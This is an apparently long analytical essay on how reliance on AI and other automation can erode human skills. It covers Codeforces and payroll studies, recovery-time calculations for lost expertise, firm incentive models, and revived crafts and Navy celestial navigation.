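Very good programmers may also avoid the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and checked their practice records for a pattern it treats as a sign of AI use. Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly, except those who had been on the roster for at least one of two elite contests, the university-level ICPC and the school-level IOI. Among recent users who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern tended to outperform the others when working without AI.

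Anyone whose skills had suffered from relying on AI would probably have failed to qualify for the elite group, so we can't conclude from this group that AI is harmless to talented people. The more useful lesson for employers is that a contest without AI can distinguish people who have learnt from AI from those who have only copied its answers, even when their assisted work looks the same.

The experiments make never-skilling plausible but not inevitable. Learners tend to learn less when they take complete answers and aren't made to practise alone. They can keep up when the software withholds the answer or the course includes unaided work. But most of the trials lasted minutes or weeks, and an occupation takes years to learn. A small loss on each new tool could accumulate over a career, or a programmer could make up for it the first time something breaks.

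### Asking people whether they have lost skills

Surveys are the cheapest way to look for skill loss, but they give the weakest evidence. Shen and Tamkin describe two surveys of office workers. In one, frequent users of AI had poorer critical thinking, and in the other, people reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. Neither survey can show that AI caused a loss of skill, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and someone who puts less effort into a task may still be able to do it.

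Interviews can reveal more about how learning has changed. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed thought they learnt less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of a system. If that is typical, junior staff may still be learning some of what COBOL programmers take with them when they retire, even as they get less practice at writing code. The interviews can't show how much the developers had learnt, because nobody tested them.

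People's judgements of their own skill are sometimes right on average. In the Trio experiment, programmers without AI thought they had learnt more than the AI group thought it had, and they did score higher on the quiz. Several members of the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding. But self-assessment can also be badly wrong, as with the airline pilots who were confident that they could fly manoeuvres on which they then scored below standard. A planner can't tell from self-assessments alone whether they are accurate.

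Managers' opinions are probably even weaker evidence. A manager mostly sees finished work, and AI may have improved the work while the person's own skill declined. A manager who has paid for AI tools, or who resents them, also has a reason to see what they expect.

Surveys are more reliable when they ask what people do. In the second fractions trial, 37 people said they had not used the AI, and chat records showed that 84% of them had sent it no messages. An employer could therefore ask programmers when they last fixed a serious fault without AI, or doctors how many unassisted examinations they did last month. The answers would give a rough measure of recent practice and help the employer decide whom to test.

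### Fewer young recruits

Even if everyone who enters an occupation learns it well, the number of experts will fall if too few people enter. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for signs of this in the records of ADP, a large US payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that were in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

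Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The shortfall, up from 15% in July 2025, came mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

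The gap was largest where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly used it to help with their own work, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from books and courses, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge from practice. This pattern is a long-term concern because people usually acquire practical knowledge in the junior jobs that employers are now filling less often.

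Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

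A planner projecting headcount needs the actual fall in numbers, which was 11%, rather than the 19%, which compares young workers with their peers in other occupations. In the earlier example of an occupation with 4,000 people, suppose the number who join each year drops permanently from 100 to 89. After ten years the occupation would still have 3,890 people, a fall of less than 3%. It would take 40 years for the whole workforce to shrink by 11%. Total employment is therefore a very late warning, and in the ADP data it grew by about 4% over the period even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

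Never-skilling could do much more damage than this fall in recruitment. If all 100 recruits used to become proficient, and only half of the 89 hired now do, the occupation gains about 45 proficient practitioners a year instead of 100. Reduced hiring accounts for only 11 of the missing 55. The other 44 were hired but can't do the job without AI, and they would appear in payroll data as normal recruits.

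A hiring slump may also be temporary. Employers could start hiring again, or take on people at 27 whom they would once have hired at 23. The ADP figures can't yet show whether the missing recruits are lost to the occupation for good or will join it later.

University enrolment gives an earlier warning than payroll data. Students who begin a four-year computing degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030 and, if they then need ten years to become experts, will be ready in 2040. But enrolment is only loosely connected to the number of experts, since many programmers studied something else and many computing graduates take other jobs. Employers can also retrain people, as Bank of New York Mellon did when it taught COBOL to Java programmers. A one-year fall in enrolment is a reason to check how many people are entering the field by other routes, but planners can't use it to predict how many experts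 there will be in 2040. Enrolment figures also don't show whether students are learning to program without AI.

### Existing measures and missing ones

The measures available today are much better at tracking who works in these occupations than what those people could do unaided.

| Measure | Colonoscopy | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner count | Medical registers and hospital staff records | Employer surveys and payroll records |
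| Age profile | Medical registers | Payroll records, which the Stanford researchers plan to analyse monthly |
| Training throughput | Numbers completing specialist training, with or without AI | Numbers graduating or starting work, with or without AI |
| Recent unaided practice | No regular count | No regular count |
| Skill decay | Detection rates, but only a few studies separate assisted from unassisted work | No regular measure |
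| Never-skilling | No regular measure | Short experiments, and contests that ban AI |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same imbalance across the economy. Records of how people use AI cover huge numbers of workers but show only how they apply the skills they already have. Experiments can show whether people are forming new skills, but only for small groups over short periods. The paper claims that nobody would be able to see if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, but it does not claim that this is happening.

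The gap would be easier to close for colonoscopy. Norway has a national register that links each examination to the doctor who did it and records whether the doctor found a polyp. If hospitals also recorded whether the AI was on, and switched it off on randomly chosen days, the register could track every doctor's unaided skill at little cost. Patients examined on those days might lose some of the benefit of AI, so hospitals would have to decide how many such days they could justify.

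For software, somebody would have to set the tests. Once a year, an employer could give a random sample of programmers a faulty program to repair without AI, and report the results for new and experienced staff separately. It would have to supervise them closely, because in an early trial run of the Trio experiment, 35% of participants broke the rules by using AI, and about 25% still did in a second run with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by recruiting participants elsewhere and checking screen recordings.

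These tests would be most useful in workplaces that have not yet adopted AI. Budzyń and colleagues could measure a fall because the Polish centres had kept records from before the software arrived. Most software firms have no such record of what their programmers could do alone, and it is too late to create one now that so many programmers use AI every day.

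## Combining the measures into a recovery time

A planner who has tested a sample of practitioners knows roughly how many could do the work today. The planner can then estimate the recovery time, which is how long it would take to have enough capable practitioners again. The method below combines measures that regulators, employers and researchers use separately. It is not an established formula, and all the numbers in its examples are assumed.

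### From a register to a recovery time

Suppose a function needs 6,000 people, and the machine that performs it will fail five years from now.

| Step | Assumed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People on the register when the machine fails | 10,000 today, with 400 leaving and 100 joining each year | 8,500 |
| People who can still do the work unaided | 20% of the register | 1,700 |
| Lapsed people restored by a three-month refresher | Half of the other 6,800 return, and three-quarters of those pass | 2,550 |
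| New people needed | 6,000 required | 1,750 |
| Teachers | 500 of the 1,700 proficient practitioners | 500 |
| Places on a two-year course | Four trainees per teacher | 2,000 |

The teachers would spend the first three months refreshing about seven lapsed practitioners each. They would then teach 2,000 beginners for two years, and up to an eighth of the beginners could drop out without causing a shortage. The recovery time is therefore 27 months if no practitioners leave in the meantime. After the first three months, the 1,200 proficient people who were not teaching and the 2,550 who had passed the refresher could cover 62.5% of the work.

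A loss is irreversible when the recovery time exceeds how long the people who rely on the function can manage without it. This function is recoverable if they can wait three years, but it is lost if they can wait only one, even though the register lists 2,500 more people than the work needs.

Lapsed practitioners shorten the recovery a great deal. If none returned, the 500 teachers would have to run three courses in a row, which would take six years. Knowing what share would return and pass is therefore especially valuable to a planner, but that number is among the least certain because most research on skill decay has tested beginners.

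### When only the teachers are left

Now suppose the planner waits until only 50 people can do the work, all of them teachers, and no lapsed practitioners remain. The function still needs 6,000 people, and each teacher can train four people in a two-year course. If every graduate starts teaching at once and nobody leaves, the number of proficient people multiplies by five with each course. It goes from 50 to 250, then 1,250, then 6,250, so the recovery time is three courses, or six years.

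However, new graduates can rarely teach well. If they need five years' practice first, those who finish in year 2 can't start teaching until year 7, and their own trainees don't graduate until year 9. The total is only 850 by the end of year 8. It then rises quickly, reaching 6,050 in year 13, so the practice requirement more than doubles the recovery time.

The original teachers may also retire. If all 50 stop after six years, the recovery takes 15 years. If they stop after a single course, it takes 16, and nobody is qualified to teach between years 2 and 7. If they stop before finishing one course, this route trains no one. The retirement date matters little as long as one group graduates, because those graduates eventually replace their teachers many times over.

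That result depends on every graduate becoming a teacher. If only a tenth do, recovery takes 24 years when the original teachers never retire and 30 years when they stop teaching after six. Some of the first graduates would be close to retirement by then.

The next table starts from the 13-year case, in which graduates need five years' practice and nobody leaves, and changes one assumption at a time.

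| Input | Starting value | Less favourable value | Recovery time | More favourable value | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 2 years | 4 years | 22 years | 1 year | 9 years |
| Trainees per teacher | 4 | 2 | 19 years | 8 | 11 years |
| Practice before teaching | 5 years | 10 years | 18 years | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| People who leave each year | None | 5% | 17 years | | |
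| Teachers at the start | 50 | 25 | 16 years | 100 | 11 years |
| Share of graduates who teach | All | Half | 16 years | | |
| People needed | 6,000 | 12,000 | 16 years | 3,000 | 11 years |

Course length matters most here. A longer course reduces the number of people each teacher can train in a year and delays every later generation of teachers. Doubling the number of original teachers saves only two years. A planner with a small budget might do better to shorten the course, perhaps by teaching only the essential part of the work, than to look for more teachers. The calculation assumes that each generation becomes as skilled as the last, but Henrich's model suggests this may not hold in very small groups.

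Two mathematical models of AI use also have a point beyond which recovery fails. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's ability can settle at either a high or a low level. If a period of heavy AI use pushes it below a threshold, it keeps falling even after they stop using AI, and it recovers only with intervention, such as apprenticeships or retraining. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn in proportion to the ability that already exists, so a society with almost none left recovers at a negligible rate. This irreversibility follows largely from the choice to make learning proportional to existing ability, although the paper presents it as a result of the mathematics. That choice is reasonable for a skill that people can learn only from a practitioner, but less reasonable where a good manual survives or another country still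 has teachers.

### The order in which warnings appear

If employers stop hiring, the number of recruits falls first, then the age profile shifts, and the headcount drops noticeably only later. In the earlier example of an occupation with 4,000 people aged 25 to 65, the figures would change as follows.

| Years since recruitment stopped | Recruits that year | People under 35 | Average age | Headcount |
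|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 45 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 900 | 45.5 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 47.5 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 2,000 |

A government that waited to act until the headcount fell by a quarter would wait ten years. If employers then resumed hiring 100 people a year, the headcount would stay at 3,000 for another 30 years, because 100 people would still retire each year. A government that tracked recruitment instead would act in the first year, but it would also get more false alarms, because employers often cut hiring for a year or two in a recession. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, which may be the start of such a decline.

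Unaided proficiency doesn't have a fixed place in this order. It can start to fall as soon as a machine takes over the practice, before employers change their hiring, as seems to have happened with some of the airline pilots' skills. It can also fall while every other measure stays the same. Suppose the occupation keeps hiring 100 people a year, but none of them ever learns to work without the machine. The average age stays at 45 and the headcount at 4,000, so a rule based on headcount would never prompt anyone to act. But after 20 years, only half the workforce has ever done the job unaided, and after 40 years nobody has.

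Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, suggests why managers may miss this. They see plausible work coming from the AI and assume that the organisation still has the skills to produce it, so they hire fewer people. The problem appears only later, when something breaks and too few people understand it. Rohde synthesises other research and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Regular tests of unaided work should therefore come first among the warning signs, with recruitment second. Planners could use both to update the estimated recovery time every year and act while it is still well below the time allowed. They need that margin because hiring teachers and setting up courses also take time.

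### An accounting firm that kept its staff but lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees lost a skill without noticing. In 2008 the firm adopted software that calculated depreciation on its clients' buildings, machines and other assets and prepared the tax reports. The software followed the complicated national rules so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them.

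In 2015 the firm's managers decided to drop the software and put everything on one accounting system. They didn't realise how much the old software did. The accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that didn't match. The accountants hadn't recorded certain differences between the accounting and tax figures because they hadn't known the software used to do it.

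Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly at the firm, and used their accounts to draw a diagram of causes and effects, without equations or rates of decay. In the diagram, people can make a burdensome task easier by working through it attentively, which is slow at first but builds skill, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. Relying on the software makes them complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill declines. The task would then be harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

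In a second loop, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to enforce training. At this firm, they encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and they never assessed the accountants' skills. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," the team leader said. FAMSyst is the researchers' pseudonym for the software.

The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to trace the errors. The accountants studied old client records, tried to reconstruct the software's calculations in spreadsheets and attended newly compulsory training. Their skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to remove the software. The study can't give an exact recovery time because this judgement comes from interviews and nobody tested the accountants.

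A practitioner count would have been almost useless here, because the accountants had stayed in their jobs while their skill declined. Counting only the firm's own teachers would have been too pessimistic, because the supplier's consultants could help. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for earlier signs, such as whether staff understand what the software is doing, keep up with the rules and check the results. These signs are easier to observe than skill itself, but they can't replace a test.

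### Why a firm might keep too little skill

The accounting firm lost its skill by accident, but a firm can also decide that a skill isn't worth keeping. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model this decision over two periods. An AI does a task better than the worker when it works, but sometimes it fails and the worker has to take over. In each period the firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. Involving the worker lowers output now but maintains a skill that the firm may need later.

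In the model, workers lose skill when they leave the task to a functioning AI. They learn most when the AI usually works but sometimes fails, since they then see good output and also get practice. To keep a worker's skill steady, the firm has to involve the worker in a share of the work equal to

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ is the rate at which an involved worker learns, and π is the chance that the AI fails. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and φ to 0.5. With those values, the worker must take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes skill more expensive to maintain, and it also gives the firm less reason to maintain it.

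The firm decides how much skill to maintain by weighing the output workers would produce during an AI failure against the output it gives up now and the higher wages skilled workers can demand later. In the same illustration, the AI completes 50% of a standard workload correctly in the first period, but the firm aims for workers who could complete only about 25% alone. If it expected the AI to fail no more than about 10% of the time in the second period, it would spend nothing on maintaining their skill.

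These percentages come from illustrative values and shouldn't guide a real firm, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. In the model, a failure costs the firm only the revenue it loses in that period. A hospital's patients or a bank's customers could suffer much larger losses. If the firm didn't have to pay for those losses, its own interests would lead it to keep less skill than those patients or customers would want.

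Competition for workers also affects how much a firm invests in their skills. A worker whose skill the firm has maintained can take it to a rival, which reduces the firm's return. But workers may also prefer a job that builds their skills, so a firm that can't offer higher pay may attract them by involving them more in the work. Singh and colleagues show that job mobility reduces investment in skill when workers care little about building their skills, and can increase it when they care a lot. Mobility can also change which workers get practice. A firm whose workers can't leave concentrates on the least skilled, who cost the least to bring up to a useful level, while a firm competing for workers may concentrate on those who are already nearly as good as the AI.

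In one example, two identical firms end up behaving differently. One involves its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker. The other doesn't involve them at all and earns 7.732, less than 4% more, because it can later hire people the first firm trained. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second. It shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not that it usually is. If it is more profitable in practice, a whole industry could run short of skill even though every firm expected to hire skilled people from the others.

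### A pipeline index for future experts

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models a firm with junior and senior staff over several decades. Seniors do the work that AI can't yet do reliably, and juniors become seniors only by practising that kind of work without AI. Catrinescu combines the influences on this practice in a *pipeline index*, which starts at 1 before AI arrives. It is the product of

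- the number of juniors, compared with before
- the share of their work that they do without AI
- the amount of work that AI doesn't yet cover, compared with before.

In the main version of the model, the firm has about 96% as many juniors in 2035 as it had in 2022. They do 43% of their work unaided, and the amount of work that AI doesn't cover has fallen to about 87% of its former level. Multiplying these gives an index of 0.36, which means the firm is producing new seniors at little more than a third of the old rate. Most of the decline comes from juniors delegating their work, which a headcount doesn't measure.

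The firm doesn't notice for years because it has enough seniors until 2032, and the share of work it can't do properly is only 1.5% in 2035. That share rises to 9% by 2050. Meanwhile, the time a typical junior would need to become a senior through unaided practice rises from 4.9 years in 2022 to 9.0 years in 2035. Catrinescu calls this the rebuild time. It applies to one person, so restoring a whole workforce could take much longer if there were too few teachers.

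The results depend on many assumptions. Catrinescu assumes that AI already covered half of the firm's work in 2022, that seniors need 90% of the maximum possible skill, and that the supplier's AI keeps learning new tasks at a certain rate, for which there is no published measurement. The model also keeps the seniors' skill constant, which probably makes the output losses too small. On the other hand, juniors in the model learn nothing from work they do with AI, but a junior who has to answer for an AI's mistakes might learn a good deal. Catrinescu leaves this question open.

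In one version, which represents AI agents that let juniors delegate more of their work, the pipeline index falls to zero by 2035. This version may be closer to how some firms already work, since Singh and colleagues report that AI writes about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. However, approving code isn't the same as delegating everything, and nobody has measured the index at a real firm.

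Catrinescu argues that firms let this happen because managers think about three years ahead. In the model, managers discount future losses at 33% a year, so a loss of €100 in ten years' time counts as less than €4 today. At the 10% rate the model uses for a worker, it would count as about €37. Wage savings are immediate, so a manager can make a profitable choice every year and still leave a successor without enough experts.

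In firms where juniors delegate nearly everything, Catrinescu expects their unaided performance to collapse first. Seniors would then spend less time on unfamiliar problems, and output would suffer only after the work changed, for example because of a new regulation. The prediction is untested, but if it is right, tests of unaided work would give a much earlier warning than production figures.

### Arbitrary thresholds

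Critics could object that any threshold for irreversible loss is arbitrary. Catrinescu accepts a similar criticism of the model's estimate of when the number of seniors will halve. That date depends on two rates that nobody can observe, so Catrinescu removed it from the paper's abstract and relies on the order of events, which stays the same under different assumptions.

A recovery time has a similar weakness, because someone has to estimate the inputs. In the example with 50 teachers, halving or doubling a single input gives recovery times from nine to 22 years. This uncertainty matters only if the length of time people could manage without the function falls within that range. If they could manage for two years, the loss would be irreversible on every estimate. If they could manage for 15 years, it would be irreversible on some estimates but not others, and the planner would need better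 evidence about the courses and teachers.

The time allowed for recovery is partly a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. That is a reason to state it openly and let the people who depend on the function help set it. A fixed headcount, such as 5,000 practitioners, involves the same judgement but makes it harder to see.

### Gamed counts

Organisations may try to satisfy a threshold without maintaining the skill. If a regulator required 6,000 names on a register, an employer could renew the licences of people who hadn't done the work for years. A staffing target could mislead in a similar way. In one version of Catrinescu's model, a firm that makes everyone use AI for at least 90% of their work increases juniors' share of its staff from 58% to 72% by 2035, but its pipeline index falls to 0.10. A regulator who looked only at the share of junior jobs would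 think the firm was preparing well for the future.

Tests of unaided work are harder to game, but an employer could still choose its best people for the test or rehearse the exercises in advance. Outside examiners could prevent much of this by picking people at random and changing the task each time. They would get more cooperation if a poor result led first to extra training rather than a penalty. As the accounting firm shows, managers can also be wrong about their staff's skills without cheating, simply because they never check.

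### The cost of upkeep

Keeping a skill may cost more than it is worth. The US Navy had to consider this when, for the first time since the first nuclear submarine, it was not designing a new one. *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study for the Navy by the non-profit research organisation RAND, compared the cost of letting design skills erode with the cost of keeping them. It recommended that the Navy consider starting the next design early and spreading the work over a longer period. If that seemed too risky, the Navy could keep more designers than its current work required, according to RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*.

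John Schank, who led the study, told DefenceTalk that rebuilding the skills later would cost more than keeping some designers and engineers at work. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) similarly advised Britain's Ministry of Defence to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when there was less work.

Both navies expected to need new submarines eventually. The case for keeping an automated skill is weaker, because people may never have to use it. As a rough rule, upkeep pays if

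annual chance of failure × loss that upkeep would prevent > annual cost of upkeep

Suppose each person costs £60,000 a year to employ, and recovering in time would prevent a loss of £1 billion. Keeping 50 teachers costs £3 million a year, which is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 0.3% a year. Keeping all 6,000 practitioners costs £360 million a year, which is worthwhile only if that chance is above 36%.

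On these figures, a small core appears to be good value, but only if it can restore the function soon enough to prevent the loss. Under the earlier assumptions, 50 teachers would need 13 years and 100 would need 11. If people could go without the function for only a year, neither group could prevent the loss by itself. The planner would need a reserve of people who could return after a short refresher. Otherwise, the planner would have to accept that people could not take back the function in time, and spend the money on a second machine unlikely to fail at the same time as the first.

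Upkeep can also look wasteful for years before it helps. In Catrinescu's model, a firm can give juniors a fifth of the work that AI doesn't cover and let them do it unaided. This raises the pipeline index in 2035 from 0.36 to 0.59, but the juniors' mistakes and slower work reduce the firm's output by about 4%. Without the scheme, the firm would lose only 1.5% that year. By 2050, it loses less with the scheme (4.7%) than without it (9.1%). A manager who expected to leave before then would have little reason to start.

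## Skills that were recovered, and skills that were not

The recovery times calculated so far rest on assumed numbers. We can test the reasoning behind them against a few real cases in which people tried to revive skills that others had given up. The cases are small and nobody measured them carefully, but they show what makes a revival possible.

### Sieves and riddles

In 2010 Mike Turnock was the last person in Britain hand-making sieves and riddles, which are sieves with a coarse mesh of handwoven wire. The Heritage Crafts Association had publicised his workshop in the hope of finding a successor, and Traditional Crafts Blog (2010) announced that he had found one, a lorry driver who had watched him work as a child. The blog credited the association with helping to save its first craft from extinction, but the association's Red List classed the craft as extinct in 2017.

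Steve Overthrow, a Somerset woodturner, read about the listing in a newsletter in June 2017, according to Homo Faber's *Steve Overthrow*. He had been a vintage-car mechanic, and he lost his job a week later. Gardens Illustrated's *Sieves and riddles* describes how he taught himself to steam-bend strips of ash, producing "huge piles of firewood" along the way. He also had to make his own tools, including a steamer built from a plywood box with a wallpaper stripper at one end. He shaped the hoops around objects of the right size, including a beer keg and a can of baby formula.

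Turnock had retired by then, but his sister happened to see a post about Overthrow's sieves online. Turnock explained the grades of wire and showed Overthrow how to make the tool that tightens the woven mesh. Overthrow said he could not have learned this through research. By March 2019, Overthrow was about to start selling commercially. Colin Davies, a cockle fisherman from Swansea who had heard about the listing on television, had also begun making sieves. The Heritage Crafts Association moved the craft from extinct to critically endangered.

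The recovery took less than two years and seems to have required little beyond Overthrow's time and materials. Since Turnock was still working in 2010, Britain had gone without a maker for eight years at most. Nobody seems to have compared the new sieves with Turnock's, but fishermen and potters buy them for their work, which suggests they are good enough.

Traditional sieve making was still recoverable in 2017 if people needed only one competent maker within two years, but Overthrow's success would have made little difference if they had needed hundreds. Homo Faber describes him as the only traditional sieve maker in the UK, so the craft may again depend on one person.

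### Crafts still listed as extinct

According to the BBC's *Heritage Crafts*, the Red List had five extinct crafts in 2023: gold beating and the making of hand-stitched cricket balls, lacrosse sticks, moulds for handmade paper, and mouth-blown flat glass. The 2025 edition reported no new extinctions and its totals still leave five crafts in the category, so they are probably the same five. Heritage Crafts now calls the category "extirpated (locally extinct)", which is more accurate because people abroad still practise at least four of the five. Bertram notes in *Heritage Crafts at Risk* that even cricket balls marked "Made in England" come from India and Pakistan and are only finished in the UK.

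Gold beaters hammer gold into extremely thin leaves for gilding. In *Gold leaf the most noble of metals* (2023), the sign painter David Adrian Smith disputes the listing and says the craft is still alive in Britain, although he describes Wrights of Lymm as the last British manufacturer of gold leaf. According to the firm's *Once a gold beater always a gold beater*, its managing director, Clive Stonehouse, has nearly 40 years' experience of gold beating and has demonstrated it to German gold beaters. The firm takes this as proof that the skill never leaves a person. A demonstration is much easier than a day's production, and the firm has a reason to praise its director, but a planner should talk to him before declaring the craft lost.

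Anyone restarting gold beating would have more to work with than Overthrow did. When the last firm in one group of London goldbeaters moved out in 1971, the Museum of London received its equipment, according to The Frame Blog's *Of gilding*, which also draws on manuals going back to the 1670s. But the craft seems to lack a market, since the BBC attributes its disappearance to cheaper imports, mostly from China. Europe also has few goldbeaters left. The Connexion's *Last beater in France has 50 shades of gold* reports that France has only one and no training course. The workers there who press the gold and handle the finished leaves learn in-house over three years.

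Paper moulds still have customers, and the Heritage Crafts Association says the alternatives are of lower quality. Ron MacDonald, the last British maker, learnt the craft in a five-year apprenticeship and taught it to Serge Pirard, who works in Belgium. British papermakers who can order from Pirard still have a supply. If they needed a maker in Britain, they would have to persuade him to move or to teach.

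Mouth-blown flat glass is being made in Britain again. A glassblower blows a long bubble, cuts it into a cylinder, slits the cylinder and flattens it in a kiln. The last British producer stopped in 2022, according to the stained-glass artist Ward in *Blowfish Glass*. Elliot Walker, who already blew glass for a living, then learnt the method at a workshop in Seattle and began making sheets in Stourbridge with a grant from Heritage Crafts. Ward bought some of his offcuts and found them easy to cut. BSMGP's *Sheet Glass Weekend* advertises that Walker now sells full sheets to other artists. His technique suits small-scale production, so he has recovered the product without matching the output of the old factories.

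### How much the Navy got back

When the US Navy began to recover celestial navigation, sextants and textbooks were still available, and several groups still taught the subject. Instructors at Kings Point taught it. The Army also spent one month of a four-and-a-half-month course for its own mariners on it, according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. Coast Guard cadets still used a sextant aboard their training ship.

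The Naval Academy and the Navy's school for ship's officers at Newport, Rhode Island, both "restored" celestial navigation, but only Newport taught people to do it. The Academy's three hours of theory consisted of slides, homework and a standard textbook, *Dutton's Nautical Navigation*. Newport gave navigators 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

The first good results at sea relied on outsiders. In 2016 Commander Justin Harts of the destroyer USS Benfold, who admitted he was "pretty rusty", asked four visiting students from Kings Point to work with his quartermasters. They navigated 1,341 miles from Japan to Guam with sextants, a watch and a pocket calculator. According to Harts's account in gCaptain, the ship was never more than four miles off its track.

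The USS Essex's own navigator, Caroline Stanton Chlaupek, began training the crew in celestial navigation in April 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. On two ocean crossings, the crew plotted the ship's position from the stars and compared the results with GPS and with STELLA, the Navy's celestial navigation software. In 2022, they sailed from Hawaii to California without either. They drifted five nautical miles off track on the first day, stayed within two for the rest of the voyage, and were within one when they reached San Diego. Distance from the track isn't quite the same as position error, but this is about as good as anyone could expect from a method accurate to roughly a mile and a half.

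The crew also learnt how to wait, a skill that isn't obvious from a textbook. They routinely went 12 hours at night without a position, and twice went more than 15 because of cloud. O'Donnell and Chlaupek write that officers used to constant updates found this "gut-wrenching". Because they would not discover a mistake until the next morning, they had to make small corrections and think carefully about each one.

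How far the rest of the fleet has recovered depends on the standard used. O'Donnell and Chlaupek believe that any graduate of the navigators' course could cross an ocean with paper charts and STELLA. Fewer could do the calculations by hand. Since 2015 the Navy has required every ship to carry out a daily celestial navigation exercise, but when O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the course whether they had ever done one, fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first duty they dropped when paperwork piled up. The Navy resumed training its navigators after a five-year gap, and 11 years later at least one ship could manage without electronics, but nobody has published how many others could.

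The table compares the cases. None of the accounts gives a total cost.

| Skill | Practitioners at the lowest point | Length of gap | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve and riddle making | None working, one retired | Eight years at most | The retired maker and the customers | Two new makers in under two years |
| Mouth-blown flat glass | None in Britain | About three years at most | Makers abroad, and British glassblowers with related skills | Small-scale production |
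| Gold beating | None on the Red List, though this is disputed | Since 2017 or earlier | An experienced beater, tools, manuals and a French firm | Still listed as extinct |
| Paper mould making | None in Britain | Since 2017 | A trained maker in Belgium and the customers | Still listed as extinct |
| Star navigation in the US Navy | Some, but nobody counted them | Five years without fleet training | Textbooks, sextants and outside teachers | Excellent on a few ships, unmeasured elsewhere |

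Every successful restart had a living practitioner to learn from, and none followed a gap of more than about eight years. These cases therefore can't show what happens when everyone who had the skill has died. They are probably also more encouraging than average, because gardening magazines don't cover hobbyists who give up after their first failures.

### Could people forget how to design nuclear weapons?

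A better-known argument about losing a skill concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons designers, like craftspeople, rely on tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. This challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not say exactly how they do it. People acquire tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it or through long trial and error.

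If nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers died without training anyone, their tacit knowledge would be lost. A later generation would still have the textbooks but would have to repeat something like the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

Mackenzie and Spinardi summarised their historical evidence on how hard it was to copy a design in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Before the wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because the work would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. The Soviet project to copy an American weapon had a detailed description from a spy, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet it took four years,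 slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the weapon. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. By the 1990s these laboratories had put much of what they knew into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that human judgement was still needed. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was falling quickly as people retired. By this account, the laboratories still depended on these designers despite owning the most complete records in their field.

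### Objections to the argument

The Soviet and British delays had several causes, so they are a poor measure of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that the Soviet Union, devastated by war, needed a massive effort just to produce the materials. A richer country with the same written information might have been much quicker.

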